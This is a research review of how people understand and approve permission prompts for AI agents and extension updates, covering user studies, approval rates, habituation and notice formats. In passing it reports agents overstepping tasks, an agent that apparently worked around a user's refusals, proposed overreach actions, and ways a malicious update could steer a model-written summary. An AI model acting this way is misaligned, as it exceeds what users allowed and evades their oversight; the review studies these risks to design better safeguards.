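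Safari's result is surprising because its dialogue was the most concrete. It warned that the extension could read sensitive information, "including passwords, phone numbers and credit cards", while Chrome's said only that the extension could "read and change all your data on the websites you visit". But four of the five scored scenarios involved changing or blocking something, such as replacing a link to a shop, and Safari's text mentioned only reading and seeing. Its readers may have assumed that the extension could do nothing else. If so, a vivid example of one danger can lead people to overlook others.

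Some of the overall rise could also come from participants answering the same questions twice. The differences between browsers are better evidence, because the researchers assigned the dialogues at random. The participants were young (28 on average) and many had a background in computer science, so the general public would probably score lower.

Privacy labels, which summarise what an app does with personal data, have a similar vocabulary problem. *Building cross-language corpora for human understanding of privacy policies* (2023) describes a study in which Tang and colleagues tested how well people understood technical terms in American privacy policies. The main survey covered 22 terms, 20 that people had commonly misunderstood in a pilot study and two that they had understood well. A low average score on this list would be weak evidence about privacy policies in general, because the researchers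 deliberately chose difficult terms. A test of update prompts that used only the most obscure argument names would have the same limitation.

People who understand the words in a prompt may still not learn what they need to know. According to *Automated Detection and Analysis of Data Practices Using A Real-World Corpus* (2024), Zhang and Sadeh found in 2023 that the labels in Apple's and Google's app stores often lack answers to important questions people have about privacy.

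None of these studies measured what people do when an update asks for more permissions than the installed version had. Felt et al. and Kariryaa et al. examined installation, and Wijesekera et al. examined everyday use. The nearest figure is the Atlassian developer's unsupported estimate of how many installations stay on old code, which concerned workplace administrators. Chrome would be a good place to study this because it already asks users about some updates.

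### Software practitioners and their agents

People who use coding agents answer permission requests as part of their daily work, and most know more about computers than the phone users in the older studies. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. They put the questions on permissions only to the 107 survey respondents who had noticed an agent asking for permission.

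In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, 24.3% said they partly did and 0.9% said they did not at all. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described partial understanding or none. Several said they could follow an agent's output but not how it decided what to do or when to ask permission. Despite their confidence, 62.6% of survey respondents sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

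The interviews may have drawn out doubts that a multiple-choice question would miss. Salerno and colleagues didn't test people's understanding, and they warn that people tend to overrate it. Their percentages therefore can't be compared with the 21% from the Android quiz, which had right and wrong answers.

Respondents also reported how they deal with a request:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
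- 33.6% skim them.
- 31.8% check which file the request names.
- 25.2% focus on the command or the title.
- 20.6% approve by default.

Respondents could choose several of these, so the figures add up to more than 100%. In another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Since fewer than half read the requests carefully, "close attention" probably often means a quick look for something alarming. That would fit with the finding that 76.6% check a request more closely when it would write or delete something or give the agent higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when it is unexpected.

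Their refusals followed a similar pattern:

| Request | Share of respondents | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% | Would never grant |
| Access to e-mail or other personal information | 58.9% | Would never grant |
| Root or sudo access (full control of the computer) | 56.1% | Would never grant |
| Deleting files | 23.4% | Would never grant |
| Deleting files | 69.2% | Less likely to grant than other requests |
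| Anything that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% | Less likely to grant |
| Read-only access | 98.1% | More likely to grant |
| Access with clear limits | 81.3% | More likely to grant |

People responded most favorably to read-only access, which makes sense for a programmer who worries about broken code. But an extension that can read a folder and contact a network host can leak files without changing them. Someone who judges each request separately could approve both permissions, so a prompt about a new network host would be more useful if it also listed the files the extension can already read.

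The interviews include several cases in which an agent stayed within its permissions but still surprised the user. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Another approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. These people probably understood the wording of the permission request, but they did not foresee what the agent would do with the permission. Predicting this is harder with an agent than with an ordinary app because the model chooses its actions as it goes.

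Refusing can be ambiguous too. A practitioner using Codex to find a fault turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on working. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Similarly, someone who clicks "Deny" when an extension asks to use a new network host may mean "don't use this address" or "don't send my files anywhere", and the click doesn't show which.

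All of this comes from volunteers who described their own behaviour and were recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and online forums about agents. In the Android study, people's reports of whether they had looked at permissions matched the observations, but many who said they had refused an app could not describe doing so. The refusals in the table are probably best read as a ranking of what worries practitioners, since many of those who "would never" grant access to e-mail may well do so when they want an agent to sort their inbox.

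### Choosing which data an agent may use

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 ordinary users in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. In each of 20 scenarios, such as booking a flight, participants decided whether the assistant could pass certain personal data to a tool. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it.

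Five of the 20 scenarios included data that the tool didn't need, so Wu and colleagues could count how often people shared too much and how often they withheld something necessary. No participant made the right choice for every piece of data, and only 18.7% were right at least 90% of the time. Oversharing was much more common than withholding, and 97.0% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once.

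In some scenarios, people first picked out the data they thought the task required, so their beliefs can be compared with what they shared. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that a tool needed it, and still did so about 38% of the time when they correctly recognised that it didn't. Correcting misunderstandings would therefore prevent some of the oversharing, but a good deal would remain.

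Whether that remainder is a mistake depends on what counts as a good decision. The study treats a choice as appropriate if it matches the researchers' list of what each tool needs. By that standard, participants overshared the name of their Slack workspace in 88.9% of cases, but many people wouldn't care who knows it. They also withheld their passport details 54.0% of the time when a task required them. Someone who would rather type in their passport number themselves is choosing sensibly, but the study counts this as an error. The results are therefore better evidence of whether people can tell what a tool needs than of whether they choose in line with their own preferences.

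Those preferences varied with the subject and the tool. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance. Within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving files stored online, which in these scenarios included documents such as passport scans. A single "travel data" permission would cover both kinds of request, even though participants treated them differently.

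When the assistant asked for data it didn't need, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. But the study encouraged caution, because Wu and colleagues asked about privacy at the start and warned in every permission question that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. On the other hand, the data was imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by sharing it. It isn't clear which effect was stronger.

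The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's choices from their earlier choices and those of similar users. Its predictions matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time, but a model of this kind could also learn a user's habit of sharing too much.

### What carries over to extension updates

Users of agent extensions seem very likely to repeat the mistake about text messages. Android users couldn't work out an app's limits from its list of permissions because they didn't know which permissions were missing. A list of capability changes leaves out even more, since it shows only what is new. A user who reads "can now send results to a web address" may conclude that the extension couldn't send data anywhere before, when it could already run any command on the computer.

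People will probably also judge updates by their purpose. The phone users, the practitioners and Wu and colleagues' participants all judged requests partly by whether they made sense for the task. But an update usually arrives when there is no task to compare it with. If the expense-report skill adds an e-mail address while the user is writing a presentation, the user has to recall what the skill normally does to judge whether the address belongs there.

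The exact percentages probably don't apply to update prompts. Android's page listed every permission of an unfamiliar app, whereas an update prompt could show two or three changes to an extension the user knows, which might make it easier to notice and understand. The decision is also different, because someone who refuses a new app loses nothing they had, while someone who refuses an update may lose a fix or, in Chrome's case, the use of the extension. These differences have opposite effects, and their combined effect is unknown without a study of updates.

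Users of agent extensions also differ in expertise, since many are programmers. They would recognise `webhookUrl` and should understand the words much better than the phone users did, but they may not foresee the consequences. The Android programmer in the coffee shop was wrong about text messages, and people in the survey who said they checked permissions averaged only 30% on the quiz, compared with 19% for everyone else. *I have no idea how to make it safer*, a qualitative study of 21 browser extension developers, found that they were often aware of the risks in their own products but lacked the knowledge and resources to reduce them, so their users can't be expected to find it easy.

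A more basic difference is that agent permissions can be much broader than Android's. Android's permission to send text messages allowed an app to do one thing, and a patient user could learn what it meant. Permission to run commands lets an agent do almost anything, and what it does depends on both the instruction text and the model. A perfect score on a test of what agent permissions mean would therefore be weaker evidence that a user can judge an update than the same score would have been for an Android app.

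### Better wording and better timing

Wording makes a difference. In an experiment by Kariryaa and colleagues, people learned more from some descriptions of the same extension than from others. *Automated Detection and Analysis of Data Practices Using A Real-World Corpus* reports a 2010 experiment in which a privacy label modelled on food nutrition tables significantly improved people's ability to find information. Wijesekera and colleagues cite earlier work in which more privacy information and personal examples helped people choose apps with fewer permissions.

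Felt and colleagues recommend that prompts describe risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". They didn't test this wording, and it has the same weakness as Safari's dialogue. It makes the cost clear but omits the possibility that the app sends personal data to its maker. For an agent extension, "can now send your files to example.com" would be clearer than "new network host", provided that the extension can read the user's files.

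A product could generate a sentence like that from the old and new declarations. Letting the extension's developer write it would be riskier. According to Wijesekera and colleagues, Tan and colleagues found that iPhone users were more likely to grant a request when it included an explanation from the app's developer. That finding is about how often users agreed, not how well they understood the request. An honest explanation could help users decide, but someone publishing a malicious update would have good reason to write a reassuring one.

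The evidence on timing is more indirect. Participants in Wijesekera and colleagues' study identified an app's access more often when they could see the app in use, which suggests that a prompt is easier to understand during the activity that caused it. But the researchers didn't vary prompt timing, and background apps may have used permissions that were harder to guess.

A client could time its prompts about extension updates better by asking about a new capability when a task first needs it, as Chrome does with optional permissions. This suits a new tool or argument but not a reworded instruction, because the agent may act on the new wording without using anything the client could withhold.

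## What happens to attention when approval is asked for often?

Habituation, the loss of attention to a prompt that comes from seeing it repeatedly, can lead people to approve permission prompts they would understand if they read them. This differs from misunderstanding. Someone who thinks `webhookUrl` is a harmless label will misjudge the first prompt that mentions it as well as the fiftieth, whereas a habituated user could have explained the first prompt correctly but clicks "Allow" on the fiftieth before reading the argument's name. Clearer wording can help a user who misunderstands the prompt but does little for one who isn't reading it.

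Approving without reading can also be a deliberate choice. A user who has seen 200 harmless prompts may conclude that the next one isn't worth ten seconds. All three cases look the same in a product's logs.

Anderson, Vance and colleagues have used brain imaging and eye tracking in the laboratory to study habituation to security warnings. These methods suit the problem because people may not notice that they have stopped looking, and so couldn't report it in a survey. But repetition doesn't make people ignore everything. Akhawe and Felt's large field study, published in 2013, showed that people heed some browser warnings. However, browsers show these warnings when they have found something suspicious, while most prompts from an agent concern routine work.

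### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers as part of the company's case for replacing most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check.

The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

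Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when it came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

That fall is consistent with habituation, but it could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, or how many testers saw it late. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that saw it late may have contained more testers who were careless from the start.

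Habituation within the session also can't explain most of the failures. About five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. If everyone had refused at the early rate, only about 36 more of the 1,053 would have stopped it. The testers may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work. They may also have seen little reason to protect a test environment with nothing of their own in it, in which case they might do better on a real project.

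### What an approval rate can show

Companies more often publish a simpler figure, the share of prompts that users approve. Anthropic's own figure for Claude Code is 97%, and its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%.

Users are much more critical of plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code sometimes presents for approval, and reject 39% of them. They often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the rate is weak evidence of whether they notice danger. It does suggest that they read some of what the product shows them.

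Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, while accepting that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The second point makes the first hard to establish. An approval rate combines three quantities:

*A* = (1 − *h*) × *g* + *h* × *b*

*A* is the share of all requests that the user approves, *h* the share of requests that are harmful, *g* the share of legitimate requests that the user approves, and *b* the share of harmful requests that the user approves. When *h* is small, *b* has almost no effect on *A*.

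Two people can have the same 97% approval rate even if only one of them reads the requests. Suppose each receives 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. The first person reads them and refuses all ten, along with 20 legitimate requests that looked odd. The second refuses 30 at random without reading any, and will most likely let all ten harmful requests through.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a language model that OpenAI uses to decide whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Unlike a human reviewer, the model can't get tired. It approved 99.1% of such requests in OpenAI's internal use, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. In tests with invented cases, it refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by transferring data nobody had asked it to transfer.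 These figures are also self-reported, and the two products require approval for different things, but they show that a reviewer can approve nearly everything in daily use and still catch most of the harmful requests it receives.

To judge whether people are careless, we need to know how often they refuse harmful requests and how many legitimate ones they also refuse. Ordinary usage data rarely show this, because someone would first have to establish which requests were harmful. Experiments can include both kinds by design. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, 80 volunteers reviewed both unsafe and legitimate requests, making 960 decisions in total.

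### A simulated day with an assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the clearest figures for ordinary users. The study analysed data from 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of e-mail, an airport trip and the tasks that followed it. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. One of the 7 was a proposal to read the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

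Yan compared three ways of deciding on permissions. In the first, participants answered a prompt for every action. In the second, a model approved eight actions by itself and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

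| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach stopped overall | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model decides first | 44 | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Participants who saw every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the overreach, so they could tell the two apart to some degree. They approved about 73% of all actions over the whole day. If only one action in a hundred had been overreach, and they had approved each type at the same rate, they would have approved about 94% overall, which is close to the figures for Claude Code. A user who approves 94% of actions could therefore still be refusing most of the overreach.

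Their choices also varied with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The phone call counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it, though many people would probably welcome it. Excluding the call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%.

The groups with fewer prompts did not refuse more overreach, which suggests that frequent prompts were not the main reason participants approved it. The gap between the first two groups is small and may be due to chance, but the group with its own rules stopped clearly less overreach than the group that saw every action, by about 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants in that group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, which they usually approved.

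It isn't clear why they said yes more often. It may partly be because those who most disliked a kind of action had already chosen "never" and so received no prompt about it. But some people also changed their minds. In 56 cases, participants received a prompt for an overreach action that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. An action may seem more reasonable when it comes with a purpose, such as helping with the budget.

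The experiment provides little evidence about habituation. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes are too few to produce the boredom that builds up over a month of work, and Yan didn't measure whether answers changed as the day went on. The money and messages were also imaginary. But the experiment does show that people can approve things they shouldn't even when the prompts are few, new and written in plain language, so reducing the number of prompts won't by itself make people refuse more.

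### When to ask

Timing also affects how much effort each answer takes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that make honest mistakes in multi-step tasks, such as filling a shopping basket or editing a photograph. If the agent asks for confirmation only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If it asks after every step, the user might as well do the task, and one participant in a preliminary study said, "I'd rather do it myself."

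The researchers built a model that places checkpoints where they should minimise total time. Its inputs are the time a person needs to confirm a step and to find an error, the time the agent needs to redo the work, and the probability that each step is right. At 90% accuracy per step, for instance, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so waiting until the end to check is usually a poor choice.

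Forty-eight people then tried both methods on simulated agents. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checkpoints and 265 seconds when participants confirmed only at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. The checkpoints reduced task time by about 29% when the error came early, barely reduced it when the error came in the middle, and slightly increased it when the error came late. In the final survey, 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints interrupted the flow of the task.

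Participants preferred more prompts to fewer, although people usually complain about interruptions. The prompts were worth answering because six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so anyone who looked carefully usually found one and saved time. Each confirmation also took 38% less time than a check at the end because there were fewer steps to review.

The second advantage could carry over to updates, since a prompt after each change would be shorter than one covering several months of changes. The first wouldn't, because most updates contain nothing the user needs to stop. Zhou and colleagues also measured time rather than safety, in sessions that lasted only about 15 minutes. A schedule designed to minimise time, assuming only honest mistakes, might put no checkpoint before a rare but disastrous action, and they suggest that high-stakes actions should always have one.

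### Turning the prompts off

Users who tire of prompts can also stop receiving them. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any command starting with `python` allows almost anything, because a Python program can do whatever the user can. About 62% of users had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

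Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI staff, including one that always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off. These users presumably know more about the risks than most people, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

Users seem to become more permissive with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users gave it more freedom. The cause could be fatigue, but it could equally be trust in an agent that has mostly behaved well. Relatedly, Salerno and colleagues advise in their practitioner study that products should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

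For extension updates, a broad approval rule does more damage than an inattentive click, because the click approves one action and the rule also approves any matching action that a later version introduces. If the expense-report skill gains an instruction to run a Python script that uploads files, a user with a rule allowing `python` would see no prompt when it runs.

### How many prompts would updates add?

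The number of update prompts depends on the rule for asking. The counts from the SchemaCaps pilot, which compared such rules on 39 MCP servers over 21 months, allow a rough estimate:

*P* = *q* × *n* ÷ (39 × 21)

Across the whole pilot, the SchemaCaps rule would have required 645 re-approvals, or about 0.8 per server per month. Asking after every change to a tool's definition would have required 2,004, or about 2.4 per server per month. A user with ten servers installed would therefore face roughly 8 re-approvals a month under the SchemaCaps rule, or 24 if asked after every change.

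The average conceals a large difference between servers. The release counts imply that the pilot covered 26 official servers and 13 by other authors, and the second group accounts for 605 of the 645 re-approvals:

| Ten servers of this kind | SchemaCaps rule, per month | After any change, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 39 | 8 | 24 |
| Official servers | Under 1 | 2 |
| Servers by other authors | 22 | 69 |
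| Average of all 39, counting new tools | 19 | 36 |

The last row adds first approvals for the pilot's 907 new tools.

These figures are only an illustration. Ameur and colleagues took at most 20 releases per server, so for servers that change often, one comparison can span several releases. A user who installed each of those releases might have to answer more questions. The changes were also concentrated in a few servers, so one unusual server could account for most of the questions a user gets in a month.

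A product could ask less often by putting all the changes in a release into a single prompt. The servers that the researchers originally considered each published about two releases a month, so ten of them would produce at most about 20 prompts a month, whatever the approval rule. Many of those releases changed no tool and would need no prompt.

Even 24 update prompts a month is few compared with run-time approvals. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Anthropic writes that its prompts required dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A developer who answers 50 run-time prompts a day over 20 working days answers 1,000 a month, so eight update prompts would add less than 1%.

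Update prompts alone are unlikely to be frequent enough to tire users, but they would reach people who are already in the habit of clicking "Allow" hundreds of times a month. If an update prompt looks like the other prompts, users will probably treat it the same way, although nobody seems to have tested this with agent extensions.

Asking more often at run time would make that worse. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined whether MCP servers, or the applications that use them, ask before running a destructive tool. Changing the applications' defaults would close most of the gaps where neither asks, but it would also produce many more needless questions. For tools that carried a warning flag but weren't destructive, users would be asked in 82.6% of cases, up from 32.5%.

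Reading an update prompt would also rarely benefit the user, since harmful updates are probably uncommon. Participants in the experiments had far more reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach and six of every seven tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study contained an error.

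## Does a short list or the full text lead to better decisions?

A user who answers hundreds of prompts a month may spend only a few seconds on an update, so what the prompt shows in that time matters.

A list of capability changes is quick to read. Software can also describe the same change in the same words for every extension, so users can compare updates and learn what the entries mean. But most skill updates change the instructions, which the list omits.

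The full text includes every instruction. Hintze similarly argues in *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* that none of the short formats proposed to replace long privacy policies has been a satisfactory substitute for a full description. But the full text takes longer to read, and a person who reads all of it still has to guess how the model will act on the instructions.

### One invoice update, shown four ways

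Take an invented plug-in that handles invoices for a small firm. It contains a skill and a small MCP server. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and schedules a payment through the firm's accounting program. Version 2.4.0 differs from version 2.3.0 in four ways:

- The server can contact a new host, `scan.example.net`, which turns photographs of invoices into text.
- The payment tool has a new argument, `payee_account`. The tool used to pay the account saved in the supplier's record, and now it can pay any account.
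- The sentence "If the bank details on an invoice differ from the supplier's record, stop and ask the user" now ends "use the details on the invoice".
- The sentence "List invoices over €5,000 separately for the user to check" now begins "List unusually large invoices".

An honest author could have made all of these changes, since suppliers do change banks and users may have complained about the interruptions. But someone who sends the firm a forged invoice, with a real supplier's name and the forger's account number, might now get paid without the agent asking anyone. The forgery would succeed only with both the new argument and the new sentence about bank details.

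| Display | What the firm's owner would see | What it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | 2.3.0 has become 2.4.0 | All four changes |
| Capability list | A new host, `scan.example.net`, and a new argument for the payment tool, `payee_account` | Both rewritten sentences |
| Changed lines of the instructions | The old and new wording of both sentences | The new host and the new argument |
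| Model-written summary | Perhaps "Reads photographed invoices, supports suppliers with new bank details and clarifies how large invoices are listed" | The host's name, the end of the question about bank details, and the loss of the €5,000 limit |

The update adds features and breaks nothing, so its version number is correct under semantic versioning and gives the owner no reason to look further.

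The capability list might rightly prompt the owner to question why the payment tool needs an account number. But they would probably assume that the agent still asks when bank details differ, because it always has.

The changed lines would serve this owner better. Anyone who pays invoices for a living can see the danger in "use the details on the invoice" without technical knowledge. The other sentence is harder to judge, because the owner can see that the €5,000 limit has gone but not which invoices the model will classify as unusual.

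Labeling that second edit "wording only" would be a mistake. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a test of differently written skills on 30 tasks with two models. Having a skill at all made a larger and steadier difference than how it was written, but the paper advises caution about treating a rewritten skill as equivalent to the original.

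A product could also show changed lines in the plug-in's settings and input schemas. The owner would then see everything in the invoice update, but would have to interpret a line such as `"payee_account": {"type": "string"}`.

### Summaries written by a model

A model-written summary may offer both benefits, because it is short and can cover the instructions, settings and code together, but it can mislead without containing a false statement. In the table's summary, "Supports suppliers with new bank details" describes the purpose of the change but omits the safeguard that the author removed to achieve it.

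Nobody seems to have measured how often models make this kind of mistake when they summarise updates to agent extensions. The nearest figure is the 91% agreement with human labels in Huang and colleagues' study, where the model only had to sort changes into fixed categories. Summarising also requires choosing what to leave out, so 91% may well be too high for summaries.

Random mistakes in a summary might do little harm. If a user gets ten updates a month and one in 300 is harmful, as assumed earlier, a summary that misses the harmful part one time in twenty would mislead the user about once in 50 years.

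That calculation fails against an attacker, whose updates aren't a random sample. The summarising model reads text that the extension's author wrote, so a malicious author can make a dangerous change sound routine or add a sentence meant to steer the summary. If the author has access to the same model, they can also try different wordings until the summary looks harmless, and publish that version to everyone.

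A safer design would have ordinary software report the changes and the model only explain them. The software can list the new host and argument and quote the changed sentences word for word, and the model can add an explanation next to each quotation, such as "the agent will no longer ask you about changed bank details". The user can then check each explanation against the original sentence. A wrong explanation could still mislead someone who doesn't read the quotation.

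### Experiments on short and full notices

No published experiment seems to have compared a capability list with the full text for agent extensions. Wen, who examined skill files as disclosures to users, wrote in May 2026 that a controlled user study was still needed.

The closest work with real skill files is a classroom exercise. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, gave cybersecurity students three skills, each with a harmless script and a risk in the instructions or settings. One included an instruction for the agent to treat related follow-up actions as already approved. The students read each skill and chose to approve it, reject it or require changes. They then ran a scanner, which printed one finding per skill, and reconsidered their decisions.

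Even with the full text, students at first tended to conclude that the skill was safe if they found nothing wrong in the script. Before the exercise, only one of the 11 survey respondents had mentioned reading a skill's instructions as something to check.

The scanner's short findings helped. Ten of the 11 said they added something to their own inspection, such as a severity level or the exact line. One student learned only from the scanner that the setting `persistence: true` would keep the agent running in the background. Other students in the class only reported what the scanner had found.

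Wen and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't collect the students' worksheets, so they can't say how many decisions were right. Half of the 22 students didn't answer the survey. The exercise does suggest that a short list can help people read the text, even people with some security training. But the scanner searched the instructions for risky patterns, which a plain list of capability changes wouldn't show.

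The best evidence comparing people's choices is nearly twenty years old and concerns software licences. In *Noticing Notice*, Good, Grossklags and colleagues (2007) took 222 people, nearly all aged 25 or under, through the installation of three programs in a laboratory. The licences came from real programs, with the brand names removed. One group saw only the licence. Another also saw a short summary before installing, and a third saw the same summary just afterwards, with a chance to uninstall.

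| Program | Installed with the licence only | Installed with a summary beforehand | Kept after a summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather information | 70.3% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| Browser toolbar | 90.6% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| File sharing | 85.9% | 30.8% | 23.8% |

The last column is especially informative because the people in it had already gone past the full licence. More than half of them gave up the file-sharing program only when they reached the summary, even though everything in the summary was also in the licence.

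The effect came from people who stopped to read. In the group that saw the summary first, those who turned down the weather program spent an average of 59 seconds on that screen, compared with about three seconds for those who installed it. People who were already suspicious may have read more carefully, so the times don't prove that reading changed anyone's mind. Good and colleagues didn't test how well people understood the terms.

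Fewer installations are an improvement only if people avoid programs they don't want. At the end, the researchers showed everyone the summaries and asked which programs they would install. With the licence alone, 56% of the group had installed the toolbar and still wanted it, compared with 59% with the summary beforehand. The share who had installed it and regretted it fell from 34% to 13%. So the summary put off many people who would have regretted the toolbar, apparently without putting off those who wanted it.

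Regret was still common with the other two programs. Two thirds of the people who installed the file-sharing program after seeing the summary said afterwards that they wouldn't install it. Because people judged the programs from the summaries, this measure of regret would miss any important term that a summary left out. An experiment that asked people to judge extension updates from their capability lists would also miss the rewritten sentences.

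Two years earlier, however, the same research group (Good, Dhamija and colleagues, 2005) had observed 31 people installing five real programs and found a much weaker effect. *Study on User Consent and Spyware*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes their main results. People noticed short notices more often than licences and found them more useful, but the notices had no significant effect on what they installed. If they thought a program was useful enough, many installed it regardless of what came with it.

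Privacy notices give mixed results too. In 2010, Kelley and colleagues compared a full policy, a layered policy, a standardised table modelled on food labels, and two shorter versions of the table's content. *Standardized format for privacy policies*, from the IGERT research-training programme, reports 789 participants. According to Kafalı (2017), in *Usable Privacy*, the experiment tested whether standard formats help people find information accurately and quickly. They did, and Crompton (2010), in *Better Formats for Privacy Notices*, reports that the standardised table performed best. The experiment did not test how people decide whether to accept a policy.

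Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, found little or no benefit from simpler notices. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes their method but doesn't give the number of participants. Ben-Shahar and Chilton built an online survey, supposedly for research on sexually transmitted diseases, that asked about risky sexual behaviour. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy or, in the control group, a blank screen. The versions differed in how closely they followed the usual advice on clear titles, concrete examples and readable type.

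The clearest version of the policy stated that the researchers would sell the data and give it to insurers. People who saw it understood their rights no better than the others and were just as willing to answer. They were also satisfied with the policy, as were the people who saw a blank screen.

An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help*, also tested short warning labels that listed only the least expected practices. Of the formats tested, these labels are the most like a capability list, and they made no difference either. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless, so he and Chilton circulated the study design to colleagues before collecting any data.

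### Why the results differ

Kelley and colleagues gave people a reason to look for information, and a good layout helps someone who is looking. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had come to fill in a survey, and the policy was an obstacle to finishing it. Users who see an update prompt are usually in a similar position, because they are trying to do something else.

The consequences also differed. In the 2007 experiment, people lost nothing by cancelling, and the summary described a program that would have affected their own computer. The harm from a survey that sells its data is more distant. Most of Ben-Shahar and Chilton's versions changed how the policy looked and read, whereas Good and colleagues reduced a long licence to its main points. This difference doesn't explain why the short warning labels failed too.

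Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) offer another possible reason in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?* They asked large samples of Americans to read either vague or explicit extracts from the privacy policies of companies such as Google. Among the 1,441 people in the part on Facebook and Google, the wording made no measurable difference, although there was evidence that they had read it closely. Many believed they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even when the extract was vague. If users of agent extensions likewise assume that they agreed to everything at installation, they may not think a precise description of the new version requires them to decide anything.

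The difference between the two licence studies may be partly chance, since 31 people are too few to reveal a moderate effect. But the 2005 participants also installed real, named programs, while those in 2007 had little information beyond the notice. An extension update is more like the 2005 case because the user already knows the extension and probably relies on it. A capability list would therefore probably change fewer decisions than the 2007 figures suggest.

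A more hopeful result from 2005 is that people choosing between two programs that did much the same job preferred the one they considered less invasive. An update can offer the same kind of choice between the new version and the old one. The owner of the invoice plug-in might happily keep version 2.3.0 and its questions about bank details. This works only if the product lets users stay on the old version, which may lack a security fix.

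### Layered notices

A layered prompt would first show capability changes, with a reason for each new access, and put the changed instructions one click away. For the invoice update, the first screen might list the new host ("to read photographed invoices") and the new payment argument ("for suppliers that have changed banks"), but users would have to open a link reading "2 instructions changed" to see the most dangerous edit.

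Evidence from privacy policies suggests that many people wouldn't click through from a short list to the full text. In late 2008, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues asked 749 internet users questions about one policy each (*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*). Each person was given the full policy, a one-screen summary that linked to it, or a report in a standard format.

One question was whether the company could use the reader's phone number for telemarketing. Of the people with the full policy, 39% answered correctly, compared with 61% for the standard report and 28% for the layered policy. The question had three possible answers, so people with the layered policy did no better than guessing. They answered faster, averaging 5.7 minutes compared with 8.2 for the full policy. Some policies were so vague that "the policy does not say" was a defensible answer, and counting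 it as correct changes whether the differences between formats are statistically significant.

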